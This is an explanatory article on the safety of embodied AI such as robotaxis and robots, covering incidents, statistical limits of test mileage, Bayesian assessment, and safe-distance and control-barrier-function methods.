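# Embodied AI: how safe self-driving cars and robots must be among people, and how that can be shown

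## What embodied AI is and why its errors cost more than a chatbot's

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses the physical world and acts in it through a machine. Li, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI in Action*, a white paper from a congress of the engineering association SAE International, count driverless cars, warehouse robots, inspection drones and care robots among its forms. An embodied system's output is a physical movement, while a chatbot's output is text that someone has to read and act on before anything in the room changes.

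In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) place the field at the overlap between research on classical robots, which have bodies but little capacity to reason, and research on software agents, which work towards goals over many steps but have no body. They admit that the term is partly marketing, since roboticists have studied such machines and their safety for decades.

Embodied AI includes robotaxis, warehouse arms and home humanoids. A robotaxi carries paying passengers with no human driver. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 3,000 of them in February 2026, and they drove more than four million miles a week. A warehouse arm on a fixed base picks goods out of a bin and drops them into boxes thousands of times a day. A home humanoid walks around a flat and does chores. NEO, from the company 1X, weighs about 66 pounds (30 kg) and costs $20,000, according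 to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. When *The Wall Street Journal* tried it in October 2025, a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything it did. Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that the first owners' robots will do only basic chores alone, and that a 1X employee will steer them through the rest by appointment.

Such machines are still a minority. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, most of which repeat a single task. Humanoid shipments are projected to rise from about 2,500 in 2024 to 82,000 in 2026.

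### The control cycle

All three machines run the same loop, many times a second. Take a robotaxi that comes up behind a cyclist.

A self-driving car such as Waymo's first senses its surroundings with cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras pick up colours and lettering, such as traffic lights and street signs. Lidar measures the shape of the surroundings by timing the return of laser pulses. Radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that no single sensor can replace the three together.

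Software then merges the readings into an estimate of what is where and what will probably happen next. For example, it might estimate that a cyclist is 20 metres ahead, moving at 15 km/h, and may swing out around a parked van. Each part of this estimate is inferred and could be wrong.

The software then plans a trajectory, meaning a path with a speed at each point, for the next few seconds. The car might pass the cyclist or hang back. In Waymo's cars, a separate program checks each trajectory before the car follows it (Waymo, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, 2025).

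Last, the car acts, as controllers convert the trajectory into steering angle, braking and motor power. The car moves, the cyclist reacts, and the loop begins again with the sensors recording a scene that the car has helped to change.

The arm and the humanoid follow the same four steps, but their sensors also report the angle, speed and torque of each joint and how far the gripper is open. The humanoid must keep its balance throughout.

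Because each action shapes the next input, the loop can correct small errors: a car that drifts a few centimetres steers back a moment later. The loop also passes errors along. If the software overestimates the distance to the cyclist by five metres, the planner makes a plan that suits the wrong distance, and the brakes carry it out exactly. For this reason, *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of more than 500 works, treats safety as a property of the whole loop rather than any one part. *From bits to atoms* (2026) also considers the supporting software and cloud services, where a fault or cyberattack can also make the machine move.

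### Separate modules, single policies and VLAs

Engineers can build this loop out of separate modules. Waymo started that way, with one model to detect pedestrians, another to track cars and another to read traffic lights. Modules are easy to inspect. If the car brakes for no reason, an engineer can open the list of detected objects and find a pedestrian who wasn't there. But the planner receives only what the modules pass on, and Waymo found that the collection of models became impossible to maintain as it grew.

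The alternative is a single neural network that takes in raw sensor data and puts out steering commands. Engineers call this design end-to-end. The network learns a policy, which is a rule that maps what the system senses to what it does. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building such systems, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Li and colleagues judge that these models use computing power more efficiently but need more testing afterwards, because it is harder to see how they reach a decision. Waymo says that pure end-to-end systems cannot meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Its blog post gives no figures to support this, and Axios points out that strict standards would favour the company with the longest record.

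The two camps are also closer than the argument suggests. Waymo, too, trains the model in its commercial fleet end to end, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes. Waymo adds readable intermediate results, such as objects and road layouts, and the separate checking program that uses them. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether something outside the learned policy should be able to block a movement.

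In robotics the single policy is often a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a neural network that takes camera images and words as input and outputs movements. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three parts. Encoders turn the images, the instruction and readings from the robot's joints into lists of numbers. A central model, now usually already trained on images and text from the internet, combines them. An action module produces the motor commands.

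The simplest way to get movements out of a language model is to treat them as words. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. Designers divide the range of each joint into small bins and give every bin its own token. If a wrist turns through 180 degrees and has 180 bins, each token stands for one degree, and the model chooses how to turn the wrist by predicting the next token. RT-2, which Xu and colleagues count as a milestone, worked this way. Many newer models output continuous numbers instead. They start from random noise and refine it over several passes into a short stretch of smooth motion.

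A VLA can draw on general knowledge that nobody taught it in the robot's own setting, but it also inherits the errors of language models. Perlo and colleagues warn that it may misidentify an object and then make a plausible but unsafe plan based on that mistake. Waymo finds vision-language models, which are similar to VLAs but output text instead of movements, too slow for real-time control and weak at judging space. It uses one to give input to a faster system. If a vehicle ahead is on fire and the next lane is free, the fast system detects room to pass, but the vision-language model can prompt the car to turn around.

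### What differs from a purely virtual model

A user who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can ask again, but a robot that breaks someone's hip can't undo the injury. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice-president of onboard software, told Axios that physical AI has no refresh button and that whoever runs the machine has to deal with the consequences.

Embodied AI also leaves people less time to catch its errors. An employee can approve an AI-written email before it is sent, but a self-driving car has to respond without waiting for approval when a child runs out from between parked cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds between a car and staff in the United States, and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres a second, a car travels 4 metres while a question and answer cross the faster link, not counting the time the person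 spends thinking. At 65 mph it travels almost 9 metres, plus another 29 for each second of thought.

Embodied AI affects people who never agreed to use it. A chatbot's user opened the app and a robotaxi's passenger ordered the ride, but pedestrians, cyclists and the crew of an ambulance behind the robotaxi have no choice about sharing the road with it. Visitors and toddlers likewise have no choice about being around a robot in the home.

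An embodied system also has to act on an incomplete view. A van can hide a child, low sun can blind a camera, and a hot pan can look the same as a cold one. Thirumalai's point that better AI does little to help when the sensors miss something applies to all three cases. A chatbot may also lack facts, but it can ask for them and wait, whereas a self-driving car has to act while traffic keeps moving around it.

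One flaw can also recur across a whole fleet. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking down on any given day. If the causes are unrelated, about one car fails each day, and a tow truck deals with it. If all the cars share one flaw with one trigger, the long-run average is the same, but all 1,000 cars break down on the same day, about once every 1,000 days.

Something like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power failure put out traffic signals across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human to confirm, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). They got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer, and cars stood waiting. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026)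 reports that cars from the fleet of 800 to 1,000 blocked roads and impeded emergency vehicles. A commentary from Stanford CIS observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, and staff may struggle to clear such a jam if their system treats every car as a separate case. Shared software spreads repairs as well as flaws, and within days Waymo had announced an update for the whole fleet.

### Why stopping is not like refusing

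A chatbot that cannot answer safely can decline. This occasionally does harm, for instance to someone who urgently needs first-aid advice, but usually the user only loses a minute. A self-driving car at 65 mph has no such option, because if it stops in its lane, every driver behind has to avoid it.

For road vehicles, most of the engineering vocabulary for this problem comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its makers designed it for. One example in the standard is driving on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Robots can have ODDs too, and a warehouse arm's might be handling boxes under 10 kg inside a fenced cell. The standard also sorts driving automation into six levels by how the human and the system divide the driving.

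| Level | Who drives | Who responds if the system fails or leaves its ODD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human |
| 1 | Human, while the system handles either steering or speed | Human |
| 2 | Human, who supervises while the system handles both | Human |
| 3 | System, within its ODD | Human, when the system asks |
| 4 | System, within its ODD | System |
| 5 | System, with no ODD limits | System |

A system at Level 3 or above is an automated driving system (ADS), and robotaxis are Level 4. A system's level describes its role in driving, not how well it drives.

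When a trip cannot continue, a Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a stable stop without a human driver, to lower the chance of a crash. The standard calls this a minimal risk condition. How the car reaches it depends on the failure. In the standard's freeway example, the car leaves the traffic lanes before stopping, but the definition also allows it to stop in its lane.

The second kind of stop can go badly wrong. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped across Wuhan. A police officer counted at least 100, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and phoned the police. Caixin Global (2026) reported that a suspected system failure had triggered safety stops, that some passengers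 were stuck on an expressway and that minor collisions followed. Police said nobody was hurt. The authorities suspended new robotaxi licences in April and began issuing them again after a review that ended in late June, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). By late July neither Baidu nor the government had published the cause. If Caixin's account is right, each car stopped as a cautious design intends, but together the stopped cars left about a hundred obstacles on the roads in the dark.

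Other robots can also cause harm by stopping. A robot arm can usually freeze safely, unless it has pinned somebody. A two-legged humanoid falls over if its motors lose power.

Operators try to avoid unnecessary stops through remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere give a vehicle information or advice while its own system keeps driving. In SAE International's example, a car stops for a large object, and a remote worker sees through its cameras that the object is an empty bag. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes from a distance. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at a time in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars, which is enough only while few cars need help at once. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* covers seven American companies, none of which would disclose how often their vehicles request help. Tesla said its staff can also drive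 a car remotely at up to 10 mph. All seven said their systems ignore dangerous advice. The senator's office doubts this and cites a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information.

### Where the contrast weakens

Software without a body can do permanent damage too. An AI agent with the right passwords can delete the only copy of a database or send money to a thief, and one with access to a hospital's systems could hurt patients. A popular chatbot also repeats its flaws across millions of conversations, although the errors don't all occur in the same physical place.

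Some robots, by contrast, cannot do much harm by bumping into people. The energy of a moving body is half its mass times the square of its speed, so a 30 kg humanoid walking at 1 metre a second has 15 joules. A 2,000 kg car at 30 mph has about 180,000 joules, some 12,000 times as much. The artificial tendons in 1X's NEO also limit the force it can exert by accident. Yet NEO can lift 154 pounds, more than twice its own weight, and even a light robot is dangerous when it carries a pot of boiling water. 1X has blocked cooking on the first units.

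### The arithmetic of errors

A level of reliability that is very good for software can be far too low for a machine that moves constantly. Rachman and colleagues imagine a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time. It would make 100 errors a day, which they say could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

A robot that makes *n* movements a day and gets a share *p* of them right makes *n*(1 − *p*) errors a day. At 10,000 movements a day, it makes 3.65 million a year, so to err only once a year it would need a success rate of 1 − 1/3,650,000, or about 99.99997%.

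| Movements that go right | Errors per day, one robot | Errors per year, one robot | Errors per year, 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 36,500 | 36.5 million |
| 99.9% | 10 | 3,650 | 3.65 million |
| 99.99% | 1 | 365 | 365,000 |
| 99.9999% | 0.01 | about 4 | 3,650 |
| 99.99997% | 0.003 | about 1 | about 1,100 |

Even in the last row, a fleet of 1,000 robots makes about three errors a day.

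These percentages mean little unless we know what counts as a movement. If a car updates its trajectory, say, ten times a second, it makes 10,000 choices in about 17 minutes. The next update replaces most bad choices within a tenth of a second, but a robot arm that lets go of a glass can't undo the mistake.

Most errors hurt nobody. A gripper closes on air, for example, or a parcel lands in the wrong box. Safety engineers therefore distinguish a hazard, anything that could cause harm, from its risk, which combines the likelihood and severity of that harm. The likelihood depends heavily on exposure, meaning how often people are within reach.

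How often a robot injures people depends on how often they are within its reach, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the 99% robot makes 100 errors a day in an area that people rarely enter. If someone is within reach during one error in 1,000, and one in 100 of those errors causes an injury, the robot injures someone about once every 1,000 days. In a hospital ward, where someone is within reach half the time, the same robot with the same error rate would injure someone every two days.

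Engineers can thus lower the risk without improving the policy, by adding a fence to reduce exposure or by using a lower speed or a softer arm to reduce severity. The danger is also hard to spot in advance. On the same figures, a month's trial in the quiet area would have about a 97% chance of ending without an injury.

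## Statistical theory: how much testing shows that serious failures are rare

A robot that goes a month without injuring anyone may be safe or just lucky. A long enough run without failures makes luck an unlikely explanation, but for deaths on the road, that run would have to last hundreds of millions of miles.

### The zero-failure rule

If a car has the same chance *r* of a fatal crash in every mile, it drives one mile without one with probability 1 − *r*, and *n* miles in a row with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. When *r* is tiny, the second probability is almost exactly e⁻ʳⁿ, where e is about 2.718.

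If a car fails at a rate of *r* per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is e⁻ʳⁿ. For that chance to be only 5%, *rn* must equal −ln 0.05, or about 2.996, so a tester needs about 3/*r* miles without a failure. The same rule works for hours, flights or grasps.

If the car completes those miles, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below *r*. This means that a car with a failure rate of *r* or higher would pass the test at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that the tested car has a 95% chance of being safe enough, because that also depends on the probability, before the test, that it was safe enough.

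*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the rule to American roads. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. Google's fleet had 55 cars at the time, and even 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Fleets have since grown, and at the four million miles a week that Waymo's cars drove in February 2026, 275 million miles would take about 16 months. But those cars were already carrying the public, and the RAND report was about what a developer could show before release.

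Suppose the target for a robot is less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the rule, showing this takes 3 million hours without such a failure. That is about 340 robot-years of non-stop work at 8,760 hours a year, or 1,500 robot-years if each robot works 2,000 hours a year. A single robot that runs for a whole year without a dangerous failure rules out only rates above about three a year.

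### When failures happen

The rule gives a minimum, because it assumes no failures. If one fatal crash happens during testing, the required distance rises from 3.0/*r* to 4.7/*r*, which is 435 million miles at the 2013 death rate. With two fatal crashes, it rises to 6.3/*r*, or 578 million miles.

Measuring a rate precisely takes far more driving. Random variation in a count is roughly the square root of the count, so an estimate based on 100 deaths is typically off by 10%. To be 95% confident of coming within 20% of the true rate, a tester has to observe 96 deaths, or (1.96/0.2)². At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that takes 8.8 billion miles.

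Kalra and Paddock also asked how much driving it would take to show that a car is 20% safer than human drivers. About 5 billion miles would give an even chance of detecting the difference, and 11 billion an 80% chance. If the car were only 5% safer, the figure would be 215 billion. The table gives their results for deaths and for two more common kinds of event.

| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
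|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

At Waymo's pace in February 2026, driving 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years. The death rate for human drivers would also change in that time, as it did between 1994 and 2013, when it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

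### What two fatal crashes can show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. News reports describe two fatal crashes involving its driverless cars in that time. One happened in San Francisco in January 2025 (NBC Bay Area). In the other, in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo and another car then hit him (Boing Boing, *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona*, 2025).

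Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles. The uncertainty is large, with an exact Poisson 95% interval of about 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have only a 2.5% chance of two or more fatal crashes in this distance if its true rate were at the lower end, and only a 2.5% chance of two or fewer if it were at the upper end. If the press had missed a third crash, the interval would be 0.23 to 3.2.

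The interval contains both the American death rate in 2013 and the much higher rate in 1994. Judging by fatal crashes alone, Waymo's cars could be ten times safer than human drivers or twice as dangerous.

Even that comparison mixes two units, because the American figure is deaths per mile and Waymo's is vehicles involved in fatal crashes per mile. The Tempe crash killed one person and involved three vehicles, so it adds one to the first count and three to the second. If fatal crashes killed 1.1 people and involved 1.5 vehicles on average (invented numbers), the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would correspond to about 1.5 involved vehicles, which is the figure to compare with Waymo's 0.74. The American rate also includes motorcycles, whose riders die about 20 times as often per mile, and kinds of road that robotaxis seldom use.

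### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades before robotaxis. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a ten-hour flight, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testing a single copy would be expected to take more than a million years to show one failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

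Road deaths are more common than that. At 25 mph, the 2013 rate equals one death per 3.7 million hours of driving, so a large fleet can gather useful evidence. But to show that its cars were 100 times safer than human drivers, a company would need 27.5 billion miles without a death, which would take about 130 years at Waymo's pace in early 2026.

Butler and Finelli examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one test program, five fixes cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to under 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years of testing.

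The other shortcut is redundancy. Three teams separately write versions of the same program, and the computer uses the majority result. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But testers can't assume independence. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. To show that joint failures are rare enough, testers would have to measure them directly, which brings back the original problem of how much testing it takes to show that a failure is rare. A driverless car has the same weakness if its planner and safety checker rely on the same faulty estimate of a cyclist's position.

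Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If an observer knows only that a system has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀). After 1,000 hours without failure, for example, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. An observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more.

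They also found that fixing bugs brings diminishing returns, because the most common bugs show up first. In one military-style command system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. Each fix might also add a new fault. A good record with earlier products adds only a little confidence in a new one. If a development method has succeeded all eight times it was used, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is 9/10.

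Littlewood and Strigini advised designing systems so that no single piece of complex software needs such extreme reliability. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, designers could not assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant needed separate protection as well. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they stood by their main argument but rejected the idea that they had set a fixed numerical limit. They noted that faster computers had made long simulated tests practical, so the doubt was now about whether the test equipment itself was right.

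### How old mileage loses its value

All these calculations assume that the system and its use stay the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by Jones (2025), quotes a message in which Strigini makes this point about the RAND study. Strigini still thinks the study's conclusion is right for anyone whose only evidence is distance driven without an accident.

Driverless cars constantly break the assumption because their software keeps being updated. Waymo, for example, updated its whole fleet after the San Francisco power failure. An update may remove a known fault, but it also means that slightly different software drove the earlier miles. Testers can count those miles in full only if they assume that the update added no new danger, but if they discard them, they have to start from zero every few weeks.

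In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Jia and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should prove that a system's failure rate is below a limit *θ*. This rate is the average of *f*(*s*) weighted by *P*(*s*), where *P*(*s*) is how often scenario *s* occurs and *f*(*s*) is 1 if the system fails in it and 0 if it does not. Moving to another city changes *P*(*s*), and therefore the failure rate, even if the software stays the same.

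Suppose, for example, that a car's only serious weakness is snow, where it has one fatal crash per million miles. In its home city, one mile in 1,000 is snowy, so the car has one fatal crash per billion miles. It would have about a three-in-four chance of driving 275 million miles there without a fatal crash. In a city where one mile in ten is snowy, the same car would have ten fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about nine times the death rate of 2013.

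He and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the curse of rarity, meaning that most of the data a system collects contain almost no information about the events that matter most. A bigger fleet only partly helps. A thousand cars can drive as far in a day as one car does in nearly three years, but if they are all in one city, they meet the same storm and the same power cut.

### Using evidence from before the road test

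Bayesian methods let an assessor count other evidence alongside miles driven, such as simulation results or proofs about a simple emergency-braking system. The assessor starts with a probability that the car is safe, called the prior, and revises it as the car drives more miles. Too favorable a prior can make the car appear safe without enough evidence.

To guard against this, the method in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) asks the assessor for very little and assumes the worst about everything else. In the paper's main example, the assessor states only how confident they are that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. If the car misses that goal, the method treats it as only just worse than a human driver, because such a car is hardest to tell apart from a good one.

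An assessor who is 90% confident starts with odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the road test has to multiply the odds by 2.1. That takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who is 10% confident starts with odds of 1 to 9, so the test has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles without a death.

Much therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could come from giving the car a simple backup system that engineers can check by conventional means. Littlewood and Strigini had already warned that a prior this strong needs a scientific foundation, and past software projects rarely provide one.

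The method also requires much more driving if a death occurs during testing. Suppose a company wants to show a rate of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, and one death occurs. The confident assessor then needs 3.9 billion miles, while an assessor who began by treating all rates as equally likely needs 1.15 billion. After a death, the worst-case assumption is that a car that meets the goal is practically perfect. A perfect car would hardly ever be in a fatal crash, so one death counts heavily against the belief that the tested car meets the goal.

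Bayesian methods can also give partial credit for earlier mileage. Suppose a car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city, just enough to satisfy the confident assessor. If the assessor is 99% sure that a second city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs another 19 million clean miles there. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. The same calculation applies to a new software version.

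*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example of a change from winter to summer in the same city. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide about as much evidence as 120 in summer, and collecting more winter data adds less and less.

Poor records can undermine these statistical arguments. Suppose a log lists four errors by a car's safety monitor in 50,000 decisions but doesn't show whether they were false alarms or missed dangers. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that an assessor who tries to use such data cautiously can still be dangerously optimistic.

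### Counting more frequent events

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths on American roads, so researchers can measure a fleet's injury rate much sooner than its death rate. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* counted 78 Waymo crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment in seven months, over a distance that was probably more than 100 million miles. A count of 78 gives the rate to within roughly 22%, which is precise enough to detect differences that a count of two fatal crashes could not.

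Inferring fewer deaths from fewer injuries also assumes that the two fall together. Suppose a driverless fleet has 80% fewer injuries than the human drivers of 2013, or about 15 per 100 million miles. If deaths fell by the same share, there would be 0.22 per 100 million miles. But if the fleet also had a rare flaw that killed one person every 100 million miles, deaths would rise to 1.22, above the human rate, while the injury rate would barely change. Human drivers' mix of minor and fatal crashes comes from human mistakes such as drunkenness and speeding, and a machine with different weaknesses may have a different mix.

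### Releasing in stages

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), a proposal for deciding when to launch, argues that only large-scale deployment can settle how safe a car is, yet the developer needs grounds for confidence before deploying it. It recommends combining testing and sound engineering before launch with close monitoring afterwards.

Bishop and colleagues developed a statistical version called confidence bootstrapping. As Salako and Muhammad describe it, a company releases a few cars, and a conservative Bayesian calculation gives a minimum probability that they will get through the next stretch without a failure. As the cars drive more miles without a failure, that minimum rises and the company can add cars. Kalra and Paddock likewise called for pilot studies and for rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives.

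The public carries the risk while this evidence builds up. A car that fails at exactly the rate *r* has, on average, three failures in the 3/*r* miles that the zero-failure rule requires. At the human death rate, that means about three deaths in 275 million miles, the same as with human drivers. A car with ten times that death rate would also have about three deaths, but in 27.5 million miles, where human drivers would have had 0.3.

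Small first stages reduce the harm, but they also provide less evidence. Over a million miles, a car with ten times the human death rate would have about a nine in ten chance of killing nobody. If its injury rate were also ten times as high, it would cause about eight reported injuries, compared with fewer than one for human drivers, and the company could stop the release there. Staged release therefore works best against dangers that injure people often before they kill. A flaw that kills its first victim would probably go unnoticed in the early stages.

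## Mathematical proof: safe distances, safety filters and what they assume

A test drive gives evidence about the situations that come up during it, while a mathematical proof can cover every situation that fits its assumptions, including ones that no car has met yet. Such a proof shows that if its assumptions hold, the system never enters certain forbidden states. For a robotaxi, the assumptions might concern how hard other cars can brake, and the forbidden states might be all those in which two cars touch.

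Leslie Lamport introduced this sense of "safety" to computer science in 1977, according to *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019). Safety means that bad things do not happen, and liveness means that good things eventually do. A car that never leaves its garage is safe by this definition, so a useful method must also let the machine do its job.

### Following distance on the road

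Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of Mobileye, applied the idea to traffic in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They aimed for less than one death per billion hours of driving, a rate they considered far too low to demonstrate by driving test miles.

Their alternative is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns five common-sense rules into formulas. A car should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or take right of way that others have not given. It should be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

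For the rule about hitting cars from behind, the minimum safe gap is

*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v*₂²/(2*B*),

or zero if this comes out negative. Here *v*₁ is the speed of the car behind and *v*₂ that of the car ahead. The car behind takes a time *ρ* to respond, might accelerate at up to *a* in the meantime, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The car ahead never brakes harder than *B*.

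Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres a second (34 mph), with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 3, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 m/s². In the worst case, the car behind covers 7.9 metres and speeds up to 16.5 m/s before it responds. Braking from that speed takes another 34.0 metres. The car ahead stops in 14.1 metres, so the gap has to be 7.9 + 34.0 − 14.1, or about 27.8 metres.

The proof that this is enough works by induction. While the gap is larger than *d*, the car may drive freely. When the gap shrinks to *d*, the car must respond within *ρ* and then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Because the gap was still just large enough when the danger began, the cars cannot touch during this response. The car is then in a safe state again, so the same argument covers the next time the gap shrinks to *d*.

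If the car ahead brakes harder than *B*, the proof no longer applies. If it braked at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it would stop in 11.3 metres, and in the worst case the car behind would hit it at about 17 km/h. A company could guard against this by assuming that the car ahead might stop instantly, but the required gap would then grow from 27.8 to 41.9 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption because traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set values such as *B*.

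RSS guarantees that a car following it will not cause a crash, and that nobody would crash if everyone followed the rules and the assumptions held. A car following RSS can still be in a crash that another driver causes. For example, if it is boxed in on a motorway, it can do nothing when a neighbouring car swerves into it.

Software can check such proofs line by line. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that RSS prevents collisions between cars moving along a lane, then translates the model into program code in steps that preserve the proof. This removes the risk of mistakes in the algebra or the programming, but the proof still holds only if the car ahead brakes no harder than *B*.

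### Distance between robots and people

Factories use a similar formula in a method called speed and separation monitoring. Sensors track people near a robot, and the robot slows or stops when anyone comes too close. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), the formula comes from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, which was incorporated into the 2025 edition of the main industrial robot standard.

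The protective separation distance is the smallest gap allowed between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. As *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets out, it includes the distance the person could walk until the robot has stopped, as well as the robot's own movement. For a person walking at 1.6 m/s and a robot moving at 1 m/s, which reacts in 0.1 seconds and then stops in 0.3 seconds, the sum might look like this:

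| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot moves before it starts braking | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot moves while braking | measured | 0.15 |
| Allowances for late detection and for errors in both positions | measured or estimated | 0.30 |
| Protective separation distance | | 1.19 |

The walking speed is also an assumption. Someone running at 4 m/s would cover 1.6 metres in the same 0.4 seconds and reach the robot before it stopped.

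A faster robot can work much closer to people if its sensors are good. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives the example of the UR10e, an arm built to work beside people. Even at 5 m/s, with a reaction time of 4 milliseconds and a stopping time of 0.1 seconds, it needs to keep only 0.236 metres from a person, before any allowance for detecting and locating them.

That allowance can be larger than everything else. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, tested neural networks that locate people in camera images against a precise motion-capture system. Within 4 metres of the camera, the best method judged depth to within 15 centimetres. At 6 metres, errors for some body parts exceeded half a metre. A person could also walk up to 1.4 metres while the images were being processed. In certain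 poses, one of the networks failed to detect the person at all, and no fixed allowance makes up for that. The study had only one test subject and one task, and its system was not meant for use in a real factory.

### Control barrier functions

Fixed distances suit simple movements, but a robot with a learned policy may move in almost any way. Engineers can add a safety filter, a separate component that checks each command and changes it if necessary. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula *h*(*x*) that measures the system's safety margin in state *x*. The safe set contains all states in which *h*(*x*) is zero or more.

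The filter allows an action only if

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*(*x*)),

where *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out, and at zero it may not shrink at all. Ames and colleagues give the main theorem, which builds on work by Nagumo in the 1940s. If some action always satisfies the condition, and the controller always picks one and varies its choice smoothly, a system that starts in the safe set stays there.

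Usually many actions satisfy the condition. The filter picks the one closest to the policy's command *u*₀, which is the allowed *u* that minimises ‖*u* − *u*₀‖². If the command is already allowed, it goes through unchanged.

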